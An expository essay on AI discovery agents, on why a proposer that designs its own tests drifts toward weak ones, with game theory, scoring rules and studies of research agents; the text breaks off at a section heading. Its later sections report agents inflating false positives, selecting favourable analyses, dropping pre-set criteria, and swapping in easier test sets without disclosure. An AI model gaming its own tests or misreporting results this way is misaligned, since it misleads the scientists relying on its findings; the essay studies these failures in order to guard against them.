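# Separating the Hypothesis Proposer from the Test Designer in AI Discovery Agents

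## What a discovery agent does, and the roles within it

An AI discovery agent is a computer system that proposes hypotheses, has them tested, and revises them based on the results. The idea is older than language models. In the 2000s, Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a laboratory robot that studied what yeast genes do. Adam held competing hypotheses as logical statements, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran the experiments with its own robotics, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Adam was the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way.

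Most discovery agents now run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write code, read papers and discuss a result in English. They are far more general than Adam, but their claims are often harder to check. Adam's line of machines logged hypotheses and evidence in a form anyone could audit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

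A coding agent can run each program it writes against a set of tests and discard the ones that fail, so every round leaves fewer candidates. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that an agent analysing existing scientific data has no such check, and that further analysis mostly adds plausible explanations. Ruling out explanations requires experiments for which they predict different results, so it matters a good deal who chooses the experiments.

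### One turn of the cycle

A discovery agent works in a cycle of five steps. A *proposer* puts forward a hypothesis. A *test designer* chooses the experiment or analysis to test it. A robot, a technician or a piece of code then runs the test. A *judge*, which may be a statistical rule, a program, a model or a person, decides from the result whether the hypothesis passes. Finally, the agent keeps, amends or drops the hypothesis, and the cycle starts again. A single model can fill all of these roles.

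In one laboratory study, *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) set several AI agents to work on defects in diamond that behave like tiny magnets and whose state a laser can read. Proposer agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggested research questions, and a "principal investigator" agent running on GPT-6 rejected 75 of them over about thirty hours. The question it accepted was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how the defects respond to any sequence of up to L microwave pulses. The principal investigator proved that the answer is L² + 1, or ten for three pulses.

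The first test design could not have counted against the claim. Its calibration points already determined the four "unknown" results by ordinary interpolation, so the new law and the old method would have agreed whatever happened. The principal investigator rejected it and designed another, in which interpolation predicted a signal of zero and the law predicted a nonzero one. The investigator also set the pass criteria and the controls in advance. An experimentalist agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took the measurements. The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but did not count because two control measurements had failed. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measuring procedure, kept the same criteria and repeated the run, and this time every criterion and control passed.

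The list of roles is a little misleading, though. Mansouri and colleagues describe a design that separates making claims from evaluating them, and it did so for the choice of research question. But for the central law, one agent, the principal investigator, derived the result, devised the decisive test, set the pass criteria and gave the verdict. Other agents checked the mathematics and whether the apparatus could carry out the test. The principal investigator still judged its own law strictly, which is encouraging, but this is only one study, and the paper describes no reward for confirming a law.

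Other systems divide the roles differently. In *Mechanist* (2026), which studies the inner workings of AI models, one agent generates hypotheses, another turns each into an experiment, and a third checks whether the experiment was valid. A fourth handles revision with the help of an outside review by GPT-5.4. Faults in the hypothesis go back to the first agent, and faults in the experiment go back to the second. This distinction matters because a failed prediction may be due to a broken instrument rather than a wrong hypothesis.

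In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), an "ideation" agent writes a fixed contract containing a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and target criteria. An "execution" agent then tests the hypothesis against an evaluator that neither agent wrote during the cycle. Fixing the contract keeps the execution agent from quietly reinterpreting the idea. But because the ideation agent also writes the plan, the system separates proposing from running more than it separates proposing from test design. A person can also hold a role. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a model drafts candidate hypotheses and the human scientist selects which one the system explores next.

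### A gene and an immune signal

One example of a hypothesis is that the gene VAV1 raises the output of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that white blood cells called T cells release to make T cells multiply. Schmidt, Steinhart and colleagues (2022) reported good evidence for it in *CRISPR activation and interference screens decode stimulation responses*. They used a variant of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that switches genes on without cutting them, targeting more than 18,800 genes in human T cells. They then stimulated the cells and sorted them by how much IL-2 they made. Cells with VAV1 switched on were over-represented among the high producers, while cells that had received a dummy version of the tool, aimed at no gene, were not.

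Now suppose an agent proposes the VAV1 hypothesis without knowing any of this. It might face any of these tests:

- **Trivial.** Switch VAV1 on in some T cells, stimulate them, and compare them with resting cells that nobody has touched. IL-2 goes up. It would have gone up regardless, since stimulation is what sets T cells producing it, and almost any gene would pass.
- **Discriminating.** Stimulate two dishes in the same way, with VAV1 switched on in one and the dummy tool in the other. If the gene matters, the dishes should differ; if it doesn't, they should match apart from noise.
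- **Impossible to pass.** Switch VAV1 on in resting cells and demand IL-2. When Schmidt and colleagues followed up 14 of their hits one at a time, the genes that raised immune signals did almost nothing without stimulation. The exceptions were the genes for the signals themselves and one other, TNFRSF1A. A true hypothesis about VAV1 would fail here along with the false ones.

Some bad tests are harder to spot. Switching a gene *off* and looking for a fall in the signal is a fair test for many genes, but it can miss genes that the cells barely use to begin with. In the same screens, the switch-off test missed genes such as IL1R1 for this reason, although switching IL1R1 on raises another immune signal, interferon-gamma. A test designer could choose the switch-off experiment in good faith and reject a true hypothesis.

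### Power, false positives and Bayes' rule

Two numbers describe what a test is worth. Its *power* is the probability that a true hypothesis passes. Its *false-positive rate* is the probability that a false one passes. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, combines them with the belief one held before. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9):

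odds after a pass = odds before × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended the first of these formulas as a simpler way to state the argument of *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). Ioannidis had argued that whether a published finding is true depends on the study's power, on bias, and on how many of the relationships a field investigates are real.

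With made-up but reasonable numbers, and a starting belief of 10%, the VAV1 tests come out like this:

| Test | Power | False-positive rate | Share of all hypotheses that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Discriminating | 0.80 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| Impossible to pass | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

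A test provides no evidence about a hypothesis when its power equals its false-positive rate. This is true of both a trivial test, which every hypothesis passes, and an impossible one, which none passes. Pollanen (2026) points out in *The Certainty Bound* that if power is lower than the false-positive rate, a pass should make one *less* confident in the hypothesis.

Pollanen also shows that raising power has a limited effect. With a starting belief of 10% and a false-positive rate fixed at 0.05, even a test that every true hypothesis passes raises belief to only 69%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.005, with power still at 0.80, raises it to about 95%. These results depend on the actual false-positive rate, which is higher than the 5% printed in the paper if a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that worked.

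In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested POPPER, an automated hypothesis tester, on claims about genes and IL-2. They used 20 hypotheses supported by Schmidt and colleagues' screens, and 50 cases with scrambled data, where there was nothing to find. Power was 0.58 and the false-positive rate was 0.082, so on average about twelve true hypotheses and four false ones passed. A pass raised the probability that a hypothesis was true from 29% to 74%.

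Outside a benchmark, these two rates are not given, and a record of verdicts cannot replace them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that records its degree of belief in each hypothesis at every stage. Across three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up as "supported". The agent may have been a good judge of its own ideas, but tests that almost anything would pass could have produced the same record.

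### Rewards and games

A *reward* is a score that a training procedure gives to something a model has done. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score counts surviving hypotheses, training will strengthen whatever makes hypotheses survive, including weak tests as well as good ideas, even if the model has no intent to game the score. A developer can produce a similar effect without training by generating a hundred pairs of hypothesis and test and keeping only the pairs that ended in a pass, which also selects for both weak tests and good ideas.

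When each role's reward depends on what the other does, the two are playing a game in the economist's sense. The game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, so the two have nothing to gain by working together. For instance, the proposer might win a point and the test designer lose one when a hypothesis passes, and the reverse when it fails. That score doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true, so a test designer could win every round by always choosing a test that no hypothesis can pass.

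An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be useless. For example, if the proposer and the test designer each earn a point for every pass, then trivial tests for arbitrary hypotheses are an equilibrium, because both roles already get the maximum score.

### Three degrees of separation

The proposer and test designer can be separated in several ways. The weakest is to use *two prompts to one model*, where the same network receives one set of instructions as proposer and another as test designer, so both roles have the same gaps in knowledge. This arrangement is common and takes few resources. POPPER gives its design and execution roles to one model by default, and so does AutoCog, the automated psychologist that Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) present in *Closing the Loop to Discover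 Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*.

*Two separately trained models* may have different gaps in their knowledge, but how different is an empirical question, since developers train on much of the same text. The diamond laboratory used models from two companies. Using separate models does not in itself give either one a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

The strongest arrangement is *two parties with different rewards and different information*. The test designer gains when a hypothesis fails, or at least gains nothing when it passes, and each party sees things the other does not. In human science, rival laboratories work this way. Information can also be split without splitting rewards. POPPER's design agent sees a dataset's column names and descriptions but never its values, so it cannot choose a test based on the answer. In the diamond study, the final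 reviewers received the manuscript but none of the conversations behind it.

The question is whether dividing the roles, to any of these degrees, makes the surviving hypotheses more likely to be true, and what the drawbacks are. By Bayes' rule, dividing the roles can help either by raising the ratio of power to false-positive rate in the tests that are run or by improving the hypotheses that are tested. But it can take extra time and computing, as with the thirty hours of rejected proposals, and a hostile or careless test designer can throw away true hypotheses.

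## Why a proposer that picks its own test is drawn to weak ones

Suppose a developer rewards a discovery agent each time one of its hypotheses passes a test, and lets the agent choose the test. Let P(H) be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The chance of collecting the reward is then

P(pass) = P(H) × power + (1 − P(H)) × false-positive rate

An agent could raise its pass rate honestly, by proposing hypotheses that are more likely to be true or by choosing tests with more power. But it could also choose tests with a higher false-positive rate, and a test that every hypothesis passes would earn the highest reward. When most hypotheses are wrong, increasing the false-positive rate raises the pass rate more than an equal increase in power does. With P(H) at 0.3, ten extra percentage points of power add three points to the pass rate, while ten extra points of false-positive rate add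 seven. With P(H) at 0.1, they add one and nine.

A judge who knows how the test works would ignore such a pass, because it gives no reason to believe the hypothesis more or less than before. So an agent facing that judge has to offer some real evidence, though not much.

### The prosecutor's choice of investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagined a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who only wants convictions, chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) but must by law report the full outcome truthfully.

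In the scientific version, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3 and the judge accepts it at 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a pass lifts belief to 0.5 only if true passes are at least as common as false ones, meaning that 0.3 × power is at least 0.7 × false-positive rate. The proposer does best by setting power to 1 and then raising the false-positive rate until the two sides are equal, at 3/7 or about 0.43. Here is how that weak test compares with some others, when the judge knows the design and reasons perfectly:

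| Test | Power | False-positive rate | Hypotheses that pass | Belief after a pass | Hypotheses the judge accepts | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.30 | 0% | 70% |
| Weak | 1 | 3/7 | 60% | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Fair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 30.5% | 0.885 | 30.5% | 93.5% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 30% | 1 | 30% | 100% |

The weak test leads the judge to accept hypotheses twice as often as the fair one does. The judge correctly believes that half of the accepted hypotheses are false. With the weak test, the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as a judge who ran no tests and rejected everything. The weak test therefore changes the verdict on 60% of the hypotheses without helping the person who relies on it.

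Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this example hold generally. When the judge accepts, they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting, because if they were any more confident, the proposer could have let more false hypotheses pass. When the judge rejects, they are certain the hypothesis is false, because the proposer gains nothing by letting a true one fail. The proposer's favourite test therefore never misses a true hypothesis, and an audit that looked only for missed discoveries would find no fault with it.

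A stricter judge forces the proposer to choose a much stronger test. If the judge accepts only at 0.9, the highest false-positive rate the proposer can use is about 0.048, and the pass rate falls to a third. In general, the highest pass rate a proposer can achieve is the prior divided by the judge's threshold. Uncertainty about the prior also gives the proposer a reason to choose a stronger test than it seems to need. The prosecutor in the original example knows the prior, whereas *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced one who doesn't. If the prior were really 0.2, a pass on the weak test would raise the judge's belief to only 0.37, and the judge would accept nothing.

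All of this depends on the judge using the test's real error rates. A rule such as "accept if p < 0.05" doesn't take them into account and treats every pass alike, so under such a rule the trivial test again wins 98% of the time.

### Researchers who choose their own samples

Human researchers can often hide a choice that the prosecutor would have had to disclose. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who privately picks where to run a trial. The treatment has an even chance of working in Milan and, separately, an even chance of working in Copenhagen. The researcher secretly learns whether it works in one of the cities, runs the trial there if it does, and otherwise runs it in the other city. An evaluator sees the result and decides whether the average effect across both cities justifies the cost.

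The evaluator in this model knows that the researcher may have peeked, and discounts the result accordingly. With even odds throughout, peeking raises the chance of the best possible result from 1/4 to 3/8, but lowers the average effect that result implies from 3/4 to 2/3 (on a scale where 1 means the treatment works everywhere). If the cost is between 2/3 and 3/4, the evaluator rejects even the best result, and both sides are worse off than if the researcher had picked a city at random. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The researcher would gain from a binding promise not to peek, but once the evaluator believes the promise, the researcher does better by peeking.

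Hunt Allcott examined 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme across the United States, covering more than 8 million people. The early trials tended to be at sites where the programme worked unusually well, and the effect shrank at later sites. Even with a sample that large, it was hard to predict the programme's effect on the average household.

A biased party's choice doesn't always damage the evidence. A lenient evaluator in the two-city model gains from the peeking, since a bad result then means that the treatment works in neither city. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random data with data that a biased party has picked as the highest values from a larger batch. If the noise follows a bell curve, the picked data are more informative to an evaluator who allows for the picking, because the highest values bunch closely together.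 If the noise is exponential, which has a fatter upper tail, they are less informative. But the evaluator needs to know the size of the batch and the shape of the noise, and real people don't seem to adjust for the picking as they should in theory. In a laboratory experiment by Degan, Li and Xie (2019), also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people played both parts of such a game. The "researchers" manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, while the "evaluators" departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate, although in theory it should sometimes have backfired.

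A proposer that can choose what to submit can exploit a test without influencing its design. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. The company knows which kind it has. If approval is worth $100 million, an ineffective drug earns $5 million on average, less than the trial costs, so no company submits one. If approval is worth $1 billion, an ineffective drug earns $50 million on average, so companies submit them all. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the trial hasn't changed.

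A false hypothesis is worth submitting whenever the reward times the false-positive rate exceeds the cost of the test. A language model reanalysing an existing dataset needs very little compute to run one more test, so almost any reward for passing will make false hypotheses worth submitting.

Bates and colleagues propose removing the profit by tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. They use an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. If the reward is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, testing an ineffective drug can at best break even on average. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) notes that this limit on the average both makes the statistics valid and makes bluffing unprofitable. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing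 under adaptive experimentation*, extend the scheme to an agent that watches the data arrive and chooses when to stop. One of their contracts pays when the evidence reaches set levels. An ineffective drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching an evidence level of 20, so a $20 payment at that level costs the regulator at most $1 on average.

This solution assumes that somebody other than the agent knows what the data would look like if the hypothesis were false. Bates and colleagues state that their model contains no hidden action affecting the outcome, but an agent that designs the experiment can take many such actions. If it runs the trivial VAV1 test, with untouched cells as the comparison, evidence of a "VAV1 effect" will accumulate whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the agent will be paid for it. The scheme can handle an agent that chooses whether to take the test and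 when to stop, but it fails if the agent also chooses the comparison.

### Weak tests without any bad intent

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted. The rule was "increasing numbers". Most people who try this task guess something like "increasing by two" and propose triples that obey their guess, such as 6-8-10, which also fit the hidden rule. Only six of Wason's 29 got the rule right on their first announcement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that obeyed it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

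Klayman and Ha (1987) gave the standard analysis of what goes wrong in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. In their terms, a *positive test* checks a case that the hypothesis predicts will fit the rule, and a *negative test* checks one that it predicts will not. Every triple that increases by two is also an increasing triple, so a person who runs only positive tests can never discover that "increasing by two" is too narrow. Both the power and the false-positive rate, as used above, are 1, which makes this the trivial test, even though the people who chose it sincerely wanted the right answer.

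Positive testing is often sensible, though, and Klayman and Ha were not criticising it as such. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", then "increasing by two" would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1-3-5 could have shown that. Positive tests are also much more efficient when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose 1% of people get a disease, and a hypothesis predicts that a particular 1% of the population will get it and is right about half of them. Examining someone in the predicted group has a 50% chance of finding a counterexample, compared with about 0.5% for someone outside it. However, the tester usually can't tell when positive testing has stopped being sensible.

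Language models also tend to favor positive tests. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because models have probably read about the original. For example, a model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and first guess "vertebrates" when the hidden rule is the broader "animals". Twelve models each played 100 games. For most models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive, and the best model in this group found the rule in 41% of games. GPT-5.2-Chat, an older model than those in the diamond laboratory, ran only 27% positive tests and succeeded in 75% of games. Across the twelve models, those that ran a higher share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). The games were built so that negative tests would usually be the right choice, so the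 results don't show that negative testing is better everywhere, but they do show that many models fail to switch when they should.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried to change this habit. They gave eleven models number rules like Wason's, and at baseline every model proposed more triples that agreed with its guess than triples that broke it. They then tried two instructions borrowed from research on people. One is to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other replaces "fits" and "doesn't fit" with two made-up categories, DAX and MED, and has the model find the rule behind each, so looking for examples of MED also means testing triples that should break the DAX rule. For models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The second instruction lowered success in some other cases. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched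 off, for example, fell from 33% to 10%.

With these prompts, a single model still proposes and tests, so separation isn't the only cure for positive testing, and adding a sentence of instruction is much simpler. But these models weren't rewarded for having their guesses confirmed. A prompt can correct a habit, though it seems unlikely to overcome training that rewards the model when its hypotheses pass.

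### Rewarding accurate forecasts instead

The best objection to separating the roles is that the problem may come from rewarding the agent when its hypotheses pass, in which case an agent with a better reward could safely do both jobs.

The better reward would be a *proper scoring rule*, which scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster expects the best score when it states its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that believes a hypothesis is 70% likely to be true expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

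Suppose the agent instead chooses a test, sees the result, and is scored on its forecast of whether the hypothesis is true. With a prior of 0.3 and no test, its expected score is 0.21. The trivial test leaves the score unchanged, the prosecutor's weak test improves it to 0.15, and the fair test improves it to 0.06. The agent therefore prefers the fair test out of self-interest, without a second party. This result extends beyond these particular numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender whose payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the receiver's belief does best by revealing everything, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes proper scoring rules as corresponding, roughly one to one, to strictly convex functions.

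Developers can already train models this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model give its confidence with each answer, and adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for being right. Developers still have to choose a scoring rule. All proper rules favour honesty equally, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that they differ in how strongly they encourage a forecaster to gather evidence that takes effort to get. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for the rule that would get a cautious agent to put the most effort into gathering such evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules as training rewards, since rules that all favour honesty in theory can still lead to different behaviour after a finite training run. None of this seems to rule out the approach, and the objection is correct as a criticism of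 rewarding passes.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who picks its own questions and wants a low average Brier score should skip the uncertain ones, even when it knows their exact probabilities. A forecaster averaging 0.09 should answer only questions whose probability is below 10% or above 90%, because even one who knows that a question's probability is 30% will score 0.21 on it on average. A discovery agent that chooses its own hypotheses can likewise improve its score by proposing ones that are almost settled already. The developer could reward improvement over the agent's starting forecast, but then the agent would benefit from starting with a bad forecast.

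*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related loophole when explaining why the confidence penalty in this kind of training should be a Brier score. The alternative, a logarithmic score, is also proper, but its penalty is unbounded. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly 0. Under the Brier score, the honest attempt has an expected reward of +0.01, slightly more than the deliberately wrong answer gets. A rule that rewards honest confidence can therefore still reward a model for deliberately worsening the outcome it is forecasting.

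Standard scoring rules also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster related to the owner of a banquet hall that the mayor will hire if the forecast is for rain. A proposer has a similar interest if promising hypotheses earn it more laboratory time. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a combined reward can deal with such outside interests. The agent receives the decision-maker's own benefit from the action taken, plus a small proper score for predicting how that action turns out. One condition is that the forecast doesn't change the result of any given action, and the outcome still has to be observed.

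That is the hardest requirement to meet in science. On a benchmark the developer holds the answers, as with the IL-2 hypotheses used to check POPPER. In a working laboratory nobody ever announces whether VAV1 raises IL-2. There are only more test results, and the decisive ones may take years or never come. A developer who can't wait might ask the agent to forecast the result of its own test, since that arrives promptly. But this turns the incentive upside down:

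| Test (prior 0.3) | Expected Brier score for the truth, forecast after the test | Expected Brier score for the test result, forecast before it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Fair | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Impossible to pass (power and false-positive rate both 0.01) | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The agent now scores best on tests whose results are known in advance, and the fair test, which it used to favour, carries ten times the penalty of the trivial one. The scoring rule is still proper and the agent's forecasts are still honest, but the agent now chooses its own test. The developer can fix this by having someone else, such as another laboratory trying to replicate the finding, choose the experiment that settles the forecast, but that already separates the proposer from the test designer.

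## What AI research agents do when they choose their own tests

Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the same data from the 2017–2018 round of a large US health survey. They told Agent A to produce evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no link. The agents could vary the sample, the weighting, the adjustments and the measure of depression, as long as each choice was defensible and they made nothing up.

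Both agents succeeded. Agent A found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression scale from 0 to 27. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no link, was 0.0006 for Agent A and 0.855 for Agent B.

The two results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. Agent A's estimate is −0.0045 per nanomole. Agent B's 95% confidence interval, from −0.0050 to +0.0060, includes that estimate and is more than twice as wide as Agent A's interval. Agent B got a null result partly because its test was less precise.

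The experiment doesn't show that agents look for convenient tests on their own. Fa and Culjak instructed the agents rather than rewarding them, and they report only one main result from each. GPT-5.2 wrote the instructions, which also specified most of the important choices. Agent A was told to use the survey's weights and to adjust for income, education, smoking and several other factors. Agent B was told to ignore the weights, adjust for little beyond age and sex, and consider a subgroup such as college graduates. Each agent could also try another analysis if the first didn't give the desired answer.

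The experiment does show that defensible analyses of one dataset can either support or contradict a hypothesis, so a proposer that chooses its own test could pick an analysis that favors its hypothesis. Human analysts can also reach opposing results from the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams tested one social-policy hypothesis on the same data and disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

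### Significant results from data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked their agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" but didn't tell them what to find. The agents could choose the sample, the details of the regression, and among nine outcomes, each measured at two dates.

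An analysis fixed in advance would give a false positive about 5% of the time. The four frontier agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. For comparison, testing all 18 outcomes and reporting the best would give a false positive 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. If a hypothesis starts with a 10% chance of being true, a pass from an agent with a 54% false-positive rate raises that chance to 17% at most. A pass from an agent with a 98% rate barely raises it.

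An agent is a program, so Gunsilius and colleagues could also rerun it on fresh subsamples of the data, some in which its chosen analysis looked good and some in which it looked bad. An agent that ignores the results should choose that analysis equally often in both. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to one specification. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem because they had drawn up the list of tests after looking at the data.

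The reruns can also be used to correct the p-value, which in simulations brought the false-positive rate back to near 5%. A developer could therefore let one agent both propose hypotheses and design the tests, then correct its p-values. But the method needs many reruns, and it assumes that each analysis would have been valid if the agent had fixed it in advance. It can't correct for an unfair comparison, such as one between stimulated and resting T cells.

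### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also bias its conclusion without changing the results much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the data that the 73 human teams had analysed. Each agent ran the whole study 20 times under each set of instructions.

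With neutral instructions, Claude Code running on Opus 4.7 declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs. When the instructions asked it to try defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis, it declared support in 18. Its estimates barely changed, though. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

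The main change was that Claude Code less often judged its results by a rule set in advance. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions cited a criterion from the plan, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Under the other instructions, only 2 of 20 did. In one run, it passed over the non-significant test that its main specification called for and counted favourable results instead. Supporting verdicts from Codex, running on GPT-5.5, rose only from 3 to 5. A separate test designer would probably have helped Claude Code little here, but a separate judge with a fixed rule could have prevented most of the change.

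Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, without asking them to select anything. This had no clear effect on estimates or verdicts. Earlier work found more steering of this kind. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which the model and the persona shifted conclusions even among methodologically sound analyses. An independent AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, so checking each analysis for soundness would not have removed the steering. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that the latest models have become resistant to personas.

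### The audit of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two open-source systems that take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. They checked for four faults using an invented task that couldn't have been in the models' training data. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

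The first was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to pick four from a list of 20, which Luo and colleagues had given random names to hide their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever the order, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. When AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group. Without those scores the figure was 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. This preference may not be self-serving, since a high earlier score is also harder to beat. Luo and colleagues also write in their summary that the systems avoid benchmarks on which their own methods do well, but the experiment can't show this, because the systems chose before running any method.

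The second was data leakage, where a system peeks at the test answers. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Nobody can predict a random flip, so a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking. This contradicts Kasirzadeh (2025), who said in a later talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek.

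Agent Laboratory replaced the test with one of its own in two runs, and AI Scientist v2 did so in five. They used either a subset of the supplied data or synthetic data they had made. Three of AI Scientist v2's runs then scored 100%. Agent Laboratory's papers didn't disclose the change, nor did some of AI Scientist v2's. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was speed.

To test for the third fault, misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and added noise that made one look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order in which the prompt listed the measures. With one measure listed first, it reported that measure alone in all 20 runs, whether or not that measure was the flattering one. With the order reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the flattering one in the other three, too few to rule out chance.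 AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures and often substituted others. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

The clearest finding was about how the two systems choose among experiments they have already run. Both produce several candidates and use a model to pick the best. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The change should not affect a sound selection procedure, because test data should play no part in selection.

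| System | Best candidate picked, original scores | Best candidate picked, reversed scores | Worst candidate picked, original scores | Worst candidate picked, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

("Best" and "worst" refer to training and validation results.)

This can happen without training or any intent to cheat. The scoring step could see the test results, and the systems kept whatever scored well. This fault and the others were hard to detect from the finished papers. A language model looked for the four faults in a balanced set of projects, including some in which Luo and colleagues had planted faults. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

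### Experiments that could not fail

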